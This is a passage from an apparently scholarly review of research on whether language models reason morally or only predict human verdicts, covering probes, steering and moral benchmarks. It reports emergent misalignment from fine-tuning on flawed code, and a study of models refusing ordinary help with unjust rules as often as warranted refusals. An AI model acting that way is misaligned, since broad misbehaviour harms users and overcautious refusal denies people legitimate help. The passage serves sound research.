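His observation about the library still holds. Even if a model has learned what every school of thought would say about the letter, prediction alone doesn't determine which school's view it gives. In a commercial chatbot, post-training mostly determines this.

### Rationalisations and shared mistakes

The reasons people give for their moral verdicts are often not the ones that moved them. Suppose a village elder writes letters condemning some unmarried couples for living together and excusing others. He always says that the young need a good example, but he condemns the couples whose families he has quarrelled with. A model trained on his letters would predict his verdicts better if it learned about the quarrels, and his explanations better if it learned the remark about the young. Asked about a new couple, it might base its verdict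 on a quarrel and give a justification that doesn't mention it.

The model would then understand the elder better than he understands himself, but a family quarrel is a cause of his verdict, not a reason for it. The objection is weaker where people are honest. If a writer condemns a broken promise because of the harm it did and says so, a model can predict both her verdict and her explanation with one rule, which is simpler than learning two. It is an empirical question how much human moral writing is like hers and how much is like the elder's. A model's fluent justifications don't help answer it, because the model would have learned to produce them either way. Lazar observes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics* that current models can easily produce justifications for any side of a problem.

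Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that predicting judgements is a different task from reasoning well. They argue that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller, and so would not show mathematical competence. They think Delphi similarly models common moral intuitions without the competence that moral reasoning requires.

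The analogy correctly describes what such a system would print, but it is less clear about what the system would have learned. Many children who subtract 17 from 52 get 45, because they take the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Others get 35. The shortest description of a large pile of their homework contains both procedures and some way of telling who uses which, so a perfect predictor of the class's answers would have learned to subtract correctly, even though it wouldn't always do so. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts both careless and careful moral verdicts could have learned what careful people attend to.

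That depends on some of the children subtracting correctly. If every child in every school took the smaller digit from the larger, the homework would contain no trace of correct subtraction. One could still look for contradictions in it. The children would answer 52 − 17 with 45, for example, but if they add correctly, they would also find that 45 + 17 is 62. Training a model to predict the homework wouldn't reward it for looking, though, because the simplest way to predict a universal mistake is to copy it. The same would be true of moral errors that nearly everybody shares.

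### Why good reasoning comes out of bad text

Lazar, a philosopher who runs a laboratory that tests models on moral problems, is more impressed by the models than most critics are. He thinks they clearly pick up some deep moral understanding from learning to predict text, and asks why they learn good moral reasoning when the same text contains so much that is "obviously bad and wrong". He also asks what post-training adds, and whether it draws out knowledge the model already gained in pretraining. He doesn't offer a settled answer.

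Part of the answer may be that bad reasoning goes wrong in many different ways. Krestnikov's experiments give this some support. When each wrong answer contained a random error, the largest model in the main experiment put 59.0% of the probability on the right answer, although right and wrong answers were equally common in its training text. When one false rule produced all the wrong answers, the figure was 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50% to the false answers being slightly shorter. A similar contrast appeared in models of up to three billion parameters. With a consistent false rule, the models favoured whichever answer was more common in training, preferring the false one in 90% of pairs when false answers outnumbered true ones by four to one.

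If moral text is similar, a model would partly discount private grudges and one-off confusions, because they follow no consistent pattern. It would not discount a prejudice that a whole society shares and applies consistently. The preference for truth over random error was also modest, and smaller models in the main experiment showed none. Moral arguments also differ from sums in that people reply to them, which may help more. A bad argument for leaving the prisoner in jail will often have a reply beneath it pointing out the flaw, and a novelist who gives a villain a specious speech usually lets the reader see through it. To predict the reply, a model has to detect the flaw. On this account, bad reasoning in the text is useful to a model when corrections accompany it. Nobody seems to have measured how much this matters, and it would work only for errors that somebody noticed at the time.

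Post-training is the other obvious candidate. Lazar describes a theory on which a base model is a kind of superposition of many possible characters, and post-training brings one of them forward. That fits the problem of many speakers, because the text would supply good and bad reasoners and the developers would choose between them. Several findings suggest that post-training selects more than it teaches. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports that base models already contain distinct moral categories, although according to *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) their arrangement reflects the statistics of the text. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) had pretrained models label moral cases from Delphi's collection without learning from human labels, and scored them by agreement with Delphi's crowd workers.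 A base model with 70 billion parameters scored about 75% without this procedure. With it, the pretrained models matched or beat versions that had learned from human labels. This shows that pretraining is enough to recover a consensus, but not that the models reached it by way of reasons.

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) searched OLMo-2's training text for the sources of its moral answers. OLMo-2 is a predecessor of Olmo 3, and its training text is also public. Most of the matching passages came from pretraining, though later stages supplied a larger share when the questions were in languages other than English. The matches were sparse and mostly in the model's explanations rather than its final decisions. So the model wasn't copying verdicts, which counts against the crudest form of the testimony view. This doesn't rule out the clerk's shortcut, which doesn't copy verdicts either. The paper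 adds that a match with a post-training example may show only where the model picked up a style of explaining, not where it learned the moral point.

Another, more deflating answer to Lazar's question is that a model's reasoning may seem good only because it matches the views of the people judging it. Lazar's group avoids assuming that dilemmas have objectively right answers, and counts a response as reasonable if it is well argued and falls within a socially acceptable range. This standard suits a chatbot that serves people who disagree. But by the same standard, educated slaveholders would probably have found a model trained on their own libraries very reasonable. A model trained on a society's writing, and then adjusted until people in that society like its answers, would tend to meet the standard whether or not it had learned any reasons.

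## What measurements inside models show about moral concepts

Some researchers measure what happens inside a model when it reads about a moral case, rather than studying its answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites an early example from 2022, in which Schramowski and colleagues found that a model's numerical representations of text arrange moral judgements in a way that fits people's sense of right and wrong.

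### Probes and directions

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for every token, called a hidden state. The small model OLMo-2 1B has 16 layers, and each list has 2,048 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. To train one, researchers run the model on two kinds of sentence, record the hidden states, and adjust the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the probe sorts the sentences correctly.

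Researchers picture the weights as an arrow in the space of possible hidden states and call it a direction. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers and the weights were 0.6 and 0.8. A sentence with the hidden state (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, and one with (−1, 0.5) would score −0.2. A sentence's score measures how far its hidden state lies along the direction. Researchers compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

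### Six probes in a small model

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson trained six probes on OLMo-2 1B, one for each concern in Moral Foundations Theory. According to this psychological theory, people's moral judgements draw on a few inborn concerns, which in this study were care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each concern had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and eight for testing, and each pair matched a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, grammar and topic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences from hand-written examples.

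All six probes reached perfect accuracy at some layer, but this is weak evidence. A probe with 2,049 adjustable numbers can nearly always sort 64 training sentences, even if their labels are random, and a perfect score on 16 test sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79%. The probes also did well at the first layer, where a hidden state probably contains little beyond the word itself, so vocabulary may explain much of their success.

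The angles between the directions are more informative. In the layers where the directions were stable, their average cosine was about 0.26. If they were linked only by a single shared part, that part would make up about a quarter of each direction, measured by squared length, and the rest would be specific to a concept such as care or loyalty. The model's representations of betrayal and unfairness therefore look different but have something in common.

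The common part could have come from the method, because any six kinds of loaded sentence might differ from bland ones in similar ways. Reblitz-Richardson checked this with six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammaticality and sentiment, each with its own matched neutral sentences. The average cosine between their probes was only 0.013. It rose to 0.53 when the probes shared one pool of neutral sentences, so the matching was essential. The experiment did not control for emotion, and moral sentences are often upsetting, so the common part may reflect emotion rather than morality.

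As a further check, Reblitz-Richardson recomputed the directions in a larger OLMo-2 model, using vignettes that psychologists had written and tested. The new directions matched the old ones poorly, with a cosine of 0.19 for care and 0.07 for authority. A poor match is unsurprising with only five vignettes per concern, but it makes it hard to be sure that "the authority direction" is a single direction.

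The structure appears early in pretraining. The Allen Institute published copies of OLMo-2 1B that it saved every 1,000 steps.

| Training step | Average cosine | Average probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 51% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 73% |
| 5,000 | 0.34 | 97% |
| 36,000 | 0.29 | 96–98% |

Nobody had told the model which sentences were moral, so predicting text was enough to produce the structure, as expected from the compression argument. But the structure is probably fairly simple, since the model learned it so quickly. The directions also didn't fall into the two clusters the theory predicts, one concerned with protecting individuals and the other with binding groups together. With only six directions, the test could hardly have detected these clusters.

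Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on 15 kinds of dilemma, one for each pair of concerns. One dilemma sets care against authority: a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The directions for a dilemma's own two concerns accounted for about 12% of its direction, compared with 4% for unrelated concerns, and the two contributed about equally. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension and not a judgement that has already resolved it. The results don't establish this, because the probes were trained to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, and that training would not have led them to pick up a verdict even if the model had reached one. Much of the other 88% may reflect style, since the dilemmas were short stories and the single-concern sentences were plain statements.

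### Fourteen models and a questionnaire

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Chenxiao Yu, Bowen Yi and colleagues studied seven base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. They found a direction for care by averaging the hidden states for roughly 200 short scenarios about care and subtracting the average for roughly 200 breaches of social convention. They did the same for fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Comparing moral wrongs with breaches of convention is stricter than comparing them with neutral text, because the subtraction would largely remove any signal for misbehaviour in general.

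The researchers then ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In all seven base models, posts about a concern tended to score higher on its direction than the comparison group, but the separation was modest. In a typical base model, a labelled post scored above a comparison item 61% of the time for authority, the easiest concern to separate, and 56% of the time for loyalty, compared with 50% by chance. These figures are probably a little high, because the researchers picked the best layer for each case.

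Post-training made care stand out more in a Llama model with eight billion parameters, but made all five concerns stand out less in a Qwen model of similar size.

The researchers also looked for finer components with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned set. GPT-5.1 described the features based on the passages that activated them most, and people checked its descriptions. In one Llama model, some of the care features responded to physical suffering and others to emotional distress, a distinction that a list of verdicts alone would not need. Other labels are implausible. One feature labelled as authority responded to job titles such as "assistant professor", and one labelled as sanctity responded to text about how the body breaks down drugs.

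To test whether the directions affect answers, the researchers steered the models, adding a multiple of a direction to the hidden state as each model filled in a standard questionnaire about moral concerns. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and concern, ratings on the relevant items rose steadily as the researchers added more of the direction and fell as they subtracted it. They chose the layer where steering worked best for each combination, which inflates the count, but so many models would be unlikely to respond this way by chance. Within the range of steering they used, scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models they checked.

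### The same parts judge theft and rudeness

A component that changes a model's moral answers needn't be specifically moral. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, point out that a prompt asking a model to complete "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" concerns a moral matter, asks for a judgement of someone's conduct and contains the word "morally", so a component might be responding to any of the three.

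To separate these possibilities, the researchers wrote pairs of phrases that differ by a few words, with one version better than the other. Some pairs differ morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differ in prudence, etiquette, taste or quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know what the study expected rated the pairs, and the researchers kept 227. They tested 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on these pairs using activation patching, which involves running a model on both versions, copying one component's output from the first run into the second, and measuring how much the answer changes.

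In each model, the researchers had already identified ten attention heads, components that bring in information from earlier words, that carried moral answers. These heads mattered about as much for non-moral judgements. Their share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the non-moral judgements, was 1.00 when the prompt contained "morally" and 0.90 when it didn't. On 400 scenarios from an existing ethics test, removing these heads still took away 37 to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, whereas removing ten random heads took away 1 to 3%. The sparse features the researchers had identified as moral responded mostly to the word "morally".

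Liga and colleagues had the models complete "is a matter of" after a phrase, and in 81 to 92% of cases the models favoured the standard that human raters had chosen. The models' information about which standard applied had little effect on their verdicts, though. When the researchers removed or swapped the direction that carried this information in eight of the models, the preference for the morally better version fell by only 2 to 11% in seven of them.

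A model that uses the same components to judge theft and rudeness could still be making first-hand judgements, since some psychologists think people also judge both with one general capacity. But the overlap is a reason for caution when researchers call components moral after comparing moral sentences only with neutral ones, because those components may respond to rudeness too.

### One bad lesson with broad effects

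In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes their control. When the training examples presented nearly the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. How far the misbehaviour spread therefore seems to have depended on why someone would write the code, which is a morally relevant fact.

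The effect is large but far from total, with a broad misalignment rate of 27.7% in that paper's experiments. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the rate varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

A leading explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model had already learned to imitate. On one version, the flawed code is evidence that its writer is malicious, and a malicious person would behave badly elsewhere too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a small group of directions that existed before the narrow training and seems to encode such characters. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the misalignment rate to 0.0%, and adding them to a model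 that had never had the narrow training raised it to as much as 45.4%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues induced misalignment at rates of up to 62% by changing single features (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). They then searched a million web documents from a pretraining collection for the likely sources of these features, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

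The effects of training a model to write bad code spread beyond code, which is good evidence that different kinds of wrongdoing are linked inside models. If the model stored its moral verdicts as separate entries, only the entries about code should have changed. But the link may just be that the same sort of character commits them. A boy who reads a lot of comics can predict that a villain who ties people to railway tracks will also cheat at cards, without understanding what is wrong with either.

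### Reading a concept and using it

Suppose a customs clerk has learned exactly which books the government censor bans. He can sort a new shipment, tell blasphemy from sedition, and recognise a borderline case, but he thinks nobody should ban books. If scientists could train a probe on his brain activity, it would find the category "forbidden" as easily as it would in the censor's.

A probe that picks out cruel acts would work whether the model encoded "people call this cruel" or "this is cruel, so don't do it", because the two nearly always go together in ordinary text. Probe results count against the idea that a model holds only a list of verdicts, but they don't show that its moral concepts guide its advice.

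A probe can find information that a model doesn't use. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), researchers looked for directions that encode people's motives in Gemma 4 12B. The direction their probe found did not work for steering the model. A direction they computed by subtracting averages did work, but only at low strength. At twice that strength, it also changed ratings for motives it was supposed to leave alone.

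### Changing the feature without changing the words

A better experiment would change a morally relevant feature inside the model, keep the text the same, and check whether the verdict and the stated reason change together. For the woman's letter, researchers could find the direction in the model's hidden states that separates stories about innocent prisoners from stories about guilty ones. They could then shift the hidden states towards the guilty side while the model reads her original story, in which the man is innocent.

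If the verdict rests on the man's innocence, the model should now tell her to leave the letter shut, and its explanation should no longer mention his innocence. If the verdict changed but the explanation still cited his innocence, it would be a poor guide to what produced the verdict. If the explanation changed but the verdict didn't, the verdict would seem to rest on something else, perhaps the words "dying mother".

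Researchers would need to ask the model whether the man was guilty, to check that the shift had worked. They would also need to try a shift of the same size in a random direction, since any large disturbance might change the answer. The order of the reply matters too. A model that has just written "leave it shut" will tend to write reasons for leaving it shut, so the reasons could change along with the verdict even if the shift affected only the verdict. Having the model give its reasons first would help, as would making it begin with a fixed verdict and checking whether the reasons still changed.

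*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) asked three models whether acts were acceptable, sometimes citing a social rule and sometimes asking them to consider the outcomes. Shi found one direction in the models' activations for the kind of question and another, almost unrelated, for the verdict. Adding the first direction to a Qwen model shifted its verdicts, but it did so by changing how the model interpreted the question, not a fact about the case. Shi measured only the probabilities of words such as "acceptable" and "no", not the model's reasons. Shi's probe for the kind of question got only 59% right on 32 freshly worded items, compared with 75% for a keyword search. Shi therefore claims only that the models are sensitive to framing.

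In *Echoes of Deeds* (2026), researchers steered a direction that encodes a history of good or bad deeds, which shifted later decisions as intended in seven of eight models. The reported outcome is again the decision. The study of 14 models measured questionnaire ratings, which come without reasons.

A model could pass the full experiment and still only be predicting human judgements. For example, it might have learned to predict an advice columnist who thinks that an innocent man's freedom outweighs a promise but a guilty man's doesn't. Shifting the model's hidden states towards guilt would then change both the verdict and the reason it predicts she will give.

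## Whether models respond to moral reasons in tests

Researchers can also test a model from outside, by changing a case and checking whether the answer changes with it. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, *Nature*, February 2026) distinguishes two abilities that such tests might measure. Moral performance is the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence is the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. A model that tells the woman to open the letter has performed well, but it is competent only if it gives that advice because the man is innocent and nothing else can free him. Competence in this sense is close to what a first-hand judgement requires.

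*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a stronger definition of moral competence, under which only agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others qualify, and current models do not. Haas and colleagues' definition doesn't require those capacities, so an experiment on a model's answers can at least provide evidence about whether the model meets it.

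### Telling competence from imitation

One obstacle to testing for competence is that a model can convincingly imitate moral reasoning, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the article, told UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, that models have in effect memorised experts' moral test questions and their commentary on them. A sensible answer to the trolley problem is therefore very weak evidence of competence.

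Haas and colleagues recommend testing models with questions that are new to them, written so that a model can't do well by predicting what the questioner wants to hear. In one of their examples, artificial insemination makes a father his child's half-brother, which could happen if a couple used sperm from the husband's father. The description suggests incest, but the wife isn't genetically related to the donor, so there is no inbreeding, and nobody has slept with a relative. A model that responded only to the wording might condemn the case for reasons that don't apply. A better answer would address whether the son felt free to refuse his father's offer and what the couple will tell the child.

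Models can also be brittle, meaning that small changes to a question produce very different answers. Haas and colleagues cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to the same questions, depending on whether researchers asked for a brief open reply or offered multiple-choice options. They want testers to run each scenario in several wordings and formats.

Another obstacle is that what matters morally depends on the context. Lying to one's wife is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. So the proposal is to write questions with replaceable parts, some morally relevant and some not. In the woman's story, three relevant parts might be whether the prisoner is innocent, whether other evidence exists, and whether her mother released her from the promise. Three irrelevant parts might be the day of the week, the colour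 of the envelope and the name of the town. If each part has two settings, there are 64 versions of the story, which can be sorted into eight groups of eight so that versions within a group differ only in the irrelevant parts. A competent judge would give the same answer within each group but different answers to some groups. A model that always answered "open it" would be consistent within each group, but it would fail the test because its answer would never change with the relevant parts.

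The remaining obstacle is that norms vary between cultures, and clever questions can't remove it. Haas and colleagues suggest that writing culturally specific tests may take a joint global effort. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

This suggests four standards for the existing experiments. A model's verdicts should depend on the morally relevant features of a case, not depend on irrelevant ones, be consistent across cases, and agree with the reasons the model gives. Anyone with the abilities Hills describes would do fairly well on all four.

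### Finding what matters in a story

Kilov and colleagues gave short stories to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked each model to pick out the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why each mattered, reach an overall judgement and name any further information it would need. Twenty-two members of the public answered the same questions, and the researchers kept the best human answer to each story. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs.

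When the 12 stories came from published collections, every model did at least as well as the public on all five tasks, though the advantages were modest. GPT-4o had the largest one at picking out relevant features, where a rater would prefer its answer to the human one an estimated 58% of the time.

Kilov and colleagues suspected that the stories had made the morally relevant features too easy to find, because people who write moral vignettes leave out irrelevant details and use words such as "steal" and "lie" that flag what is at stake. For a second experiment, the researchers took 12 unpublished stories, removed the morally loaded language and embedded the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Three of the six models now did significantly worse than the public at picking out what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst, with an estimate implying that raters would prefer its answer about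 41% of the time. The other three were level with the public, and no model was significantly worse at explaining why the features mattered or at reaching a conclusion.

This is some evidence that models find relevant features less easily when nobody has highlighted them. But the two experiments also used different stories, different human answers and different raters, mostly North American in the first and mostly British in the second, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the added detail.

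For *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy to write a rubric for each of 1,000 dilemmas. Each rubric listed at least 20 points that a good analysis should make or avoid, weighted by importance. The dilemmas included whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked out of kindness, and whether a research program should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Another model, GPT-oss-120b, then checked the thinking traces of 14 models against the rubrics.

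| What the criteria covered | Average met | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying relevant considerations | 52.7% | 32.1% to 69.1% |
| Reasoning clearly | 53.6% | 32.1% to 71.0% |
| Weighing considerations against each other | 47.9% | 26.9% to 65.1% |
| Giving helpful guidance | 50.1% | 27.0% to 71.1% |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 81.1% | 72.0% to 85.5% |

The models did worst at explaining how considerations relate to each other. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the link between students' heavy reliance on an AI chess tutor and how they would play in their next tournament.

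A score of about 50% is hard to interpret, though. To check that the rubrics didn't favour either side of a dilemma, Chiu and colleagues had experts write careful analyses of 30 cases, some arguing for one conclusion and some for the other. The two sets of analyses scored 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The experts wrote only about 500 words each, and longer answers tend to meet more criteria, so their scores can't be compared fairly with the models' scores. Still, since careful expert analyses scored only slightly above half, a model's score of about half doesn't show that it reasons badly.

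Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that the low scores were largely due to the test method. Chiu and colleagues had asked philosophers to write checklists but models to write analyses, so Zhu and Lazar asked models to write checklists too. On 100 of the dilemmas, checklists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' checklists, whereas the same models' analyses had scored 68 to 72%.

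Zhu and Lazar also found that the philosophers had often broken their instructions by writing criteria that were too specific or that combined several demands. GPT-5.4 proposed new wording for these criteria, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the proposals. This changed 44% of all the criteria, and the average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3. The rise is partly a result of the revision itself, because looser criteria are easier for any model to meet and both models that revised them were among the 13.

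A second result is a reason not to read too much into the checklists. Mistral 7B, a small, old model, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' points, nearly as much as Claude Opus 4.6, although its analyses scored only 54%. Either small models know almost as much about morality as large ones, or it is easy to list the considerations that usually come up in a dilemma. If it is easy, a model could do it by having read a lot of moral discussion.

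Zhu and Lazar report that the models' checklists contained 2.26 times as many unshared points as the philosophers'. Many of these concerned how to frame or present an analysis, or how humble to be about its conclusions. Without those two categories, the ratio falls to about 1.4. Zhu and Lazar accept that critics might not count all of the extra points as moral considerations. They also say that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgements for the right sort of reasons.

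A checklist can't show whether a model responds to moral reasons, because the case stays the same throughout. A model may write that a prisoner's innocence matters, yet give the same verdict when he is guilty.

### Labels, order and distraction

*Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an earlier study by Kazuhiro Takemoto, who had given models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes. In each dilemma, the model had to choose between two outcomes, labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2". Takemoto inferred from thousands of choices whether a model preferred to spare, for example, the young, the law-abiding or the larger group.

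Oh and Demberg first reproduced the results for Llama 2 7B, a small chat model, with 50,000 scenarios. When they relabelled the options "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the scenarios, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost all its apparent preferences reversed. Swapping which outcome was called "Case 1" also changed the results substantially.

A bias towards one label can look like a moral preference. If the option marked (B) happens to spare the passengers in 60% of the dilemmas, a model that always answers (B) will seem to favour passengers. Oh and Demberg found that features were spread unevenly across the labels in Takemoto's scenarios. When they balanced the scenarios, some models chose more or less at random on several dimensions.

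So those verdicts didn't rest on who would die. But the dilemmas were close, and the instructions required a one-word answer. Oh and Demberg had to discard as invalid some replies saying that the model couldn't choose because people would die either way, though they considered this a good response in principle. When one option was clearly better, the models chose accurately whatever the wording.

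Another test is whether models ignore distracting material, and here the findings seem to conflict. According to Zhu and Lazar, Shaw and colleagues (2026) found that incidental emotional context could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in cases with little ambiguity. Lazar reports the opposite from his own group. They generated 1,000 cases, ranging from intimate relationships to public affairs, and had models list the morally relevant features of each. They then added irrelevant detail, a surrounding chat transcript, or distractions from Shaw and colleagues' study, and the lists changed little. Lazar takes this to mean that models disregard irrelevant material, and thinks it supersedes the worrying result from Kilov and colleagues' 12 stories.

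Both findings could be right, because Shaw and colleagues looked at judgements and Lazar's group looked at lists of features. A juror whose verdict was swayed by a moving speech might still list all the relevant evidence. Lazar's group compared each model's list with that model's earlier list, so the test measures stability, and a model that overlooked the same feature both times would do well. Lazar admits that the test may be too easy to distinguish good models from each other, though a model with only half a billion parameters did poorly.

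### Strengthening a reason

If a feature of an option counts in its favour, more of that feature should not make the option less attractive. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) built a test on this idea in *Incoherent Values?*. They took statements describing outcomes and had a model write seven versions of each, ranging from least to most of whatever made the outcome desirable. After checking these "ladders", they kept 100. They then pitted each version against 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, swapping the order of the options half the time.

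Suppose a model is asked to choose between statements. One says that a volunteer visits a lonely neighbour every week, and a stronger version says that he visits twice a week and brings dinner. The rival statement says that the town library gets new chairs. A model that picks the weekly visit over the chairs in 12 of 20 trials should pick the stronger version over the chairs in at least 12. If it does so in only eight, its preferences don't follow the reason it seemed to be acting on.

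Ajayi and colleagues measured the share of ladders on which the win rate never fell from one rung to the next. For the standard GPT-5.4, it was 41.3% when the model answered at once and 58.6% when it could reason first. The smaller Mini version scored higher, at 54.1% and 74.3%. In all three sizes they tested, letting the model reason first made a larger difference than using a bigger model. For comparison, Lazar reports a score of 10% for a base model, GLM 4.5, and 70 to 80% for the best models.

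The test is strict, because one small dip among seven rungs counts as a failure, and people might not do very well on it either. But when Lazar's group asked the models to compare two rungs of the same ladder, the models chose the better one about 97% of the time. They identified the second visit and the dinner as improvements but didn't reliably apply this when choosing between visits and chairs, which is a failure of both coherence and sensitivity to a relevant feature.

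The models were more coherent about statements that resemble their post-training data than about others. Lazar's hypothesis, which his group hasn't yet tested, is that post-training gives a model a settled character only on the topics it covers, and that elsewhere the model reflects the mixed preferences of everyone whose writing it learned from. If so, the testimony view might describe a chatbot's verdicts better on unusual topics than on familiar ones.

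The preferences in this experiment were about outcomes, not verdicts on anyone's conduct. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), another project Lazar describes, comes closer to practice. It tested models with requests for help in getting round a rule. In some cases the rule was unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no authority, or it had an obvious exception, and helping would have hurt nobody. In control cases, refusal was clearly justified. GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both conditions, while Grok was willing to help in many cases of both kinds. Claude and Gemini distinguished between them better but also refused too often.

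Whether a rule deserves obedience is clearly morally relevant, but the GPT models' behaviour hardly varied with it. Lazar attributes this to their post-training rather than a lack of ability. He distinguishes analytical competence (recognising what the reasons support) from practical competence (being disposed to act on them). A model might have the first without the second if, for example, it could write an excellent essay on unjust rules but still refused to help a tenant who faces an absurd one.

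### Stated reasons and choices

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, asked whether models' choices match the reasons they give. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. People at the lowest stage reason from fear of punishment, those at the fourth from rules and social order, and those at the highest two from abstract principles. The researchers gave 13 models six well-known dilemmas, one of them about a broken promise, in three styles of prompt. Other models then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 replies.

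Kasat and colleagues classed 86% of the models' replies in the top two stages of moral reasoning, where they put about 20% of human adults. About half of adults reason at the fourth stage, compared with 10% of the models' replies. A model's stage hardly changed between dilemmas. Stated reasons and choices were strongly associated overall, but some models, including Llama 4 Scout and GPT-oss-120b, tended to give high-minded reasons for choices that the researchers classed at the third or fourth stage. Kasat and colleagues call this mismatch "moral decoupling". They suggest that training has taught models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the substance, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

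The mismatch between a model's reasons and its choices rests on an unsound measure, because choices don't have stages in the way that reasons do. In one of Kohlberg's dilemmas, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug. Kohlberg scored people on why they thought he should or shouldn't steal it, and someone at any stage can give either answer. A model that appeals to the value of life and then advises Heinz to obey the law may have weighed both. The uniformity across dilemmas is also weak evidence, because someone who always argued from principle would score the same each time.

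Even perfect agreement between a model's reasons and its choices would not show that the reasons led to the choices. Kasat and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that models' written reasoning often fails to reflect how they arrived at their answers. A model that had learned to write suitable reasons for whatever it chose would also show perfect agreement. A more informative test would be to remove the reason a model cites from the case and ask again. If the model advised Heinz to steal because his wife would otherwise die, it should change its advice when she is certain to recover without the drug.

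### Why readers' approval is not enough

Zhu and Lazar cite Dillion and colleagues (2025), who found that a language model can rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. May says that in recent studies many ordinary people preferred an AI's moral reasoning to that of the Ethicist, an advice column in the *New York Times*. Results like these are good evidence of moral performance, and there is some value in giving people who want advice answers they find thoughtful.

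Human ratings of a model's moral answers are much weaker evidence of competence than tests that vary the facts of a case. A rater usually sees one answer to one version of a case, and so can't tell whether the answer would change if the facts did. A table of verdicts copied from an advice columnist would get excellent ratings, even though it couldn't respond to a change in the facts.

Length and style may also sway raters. Lazar thinks they often do, and Kilov and colleagues list style as a limitation of their own experiments. In the second of those experiments, raters found professional philosophers no better than the public on any of the five tasks. Philosophers may really be no better at judging everyday cases, or raters may not easily recognise good moral reasoning. The AdviceAI experiments, in which good reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none, give some support to the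 second explanation.

### Where the two readings part

| Study | Some of the models tested | Standard it bears on | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues | GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Relevant features, irrelevant features | Level with people or better on tidy stories, three of six worse on cluttered ones |
| *MoReBench* | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Relevant features | About half of the experts' points |
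| Zhu and Lazar | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 | Relevant features | Over 80% of the points when writing checklists |
| Oh and Demberg | Llama 2 7B | Irrelevant features | Choices changed with the labels |
| Lazar, on distraction | Several, one of them very small | Irrelevant features | Lists of features stayed stable |
| Ajayi and colleagues | GPT-5.4 in three sizes | Coherence, relevant features | Often failed to follow a strengthened reason |
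| Lazar, on unjust rules | GPT, Grok, Claude, Gemini | Relevant features | GPT and Grok hardly distinguished the cases |
| Kasat and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 | Agreement of reasons with verdicts | Mostly agreed, with gaps in some models |

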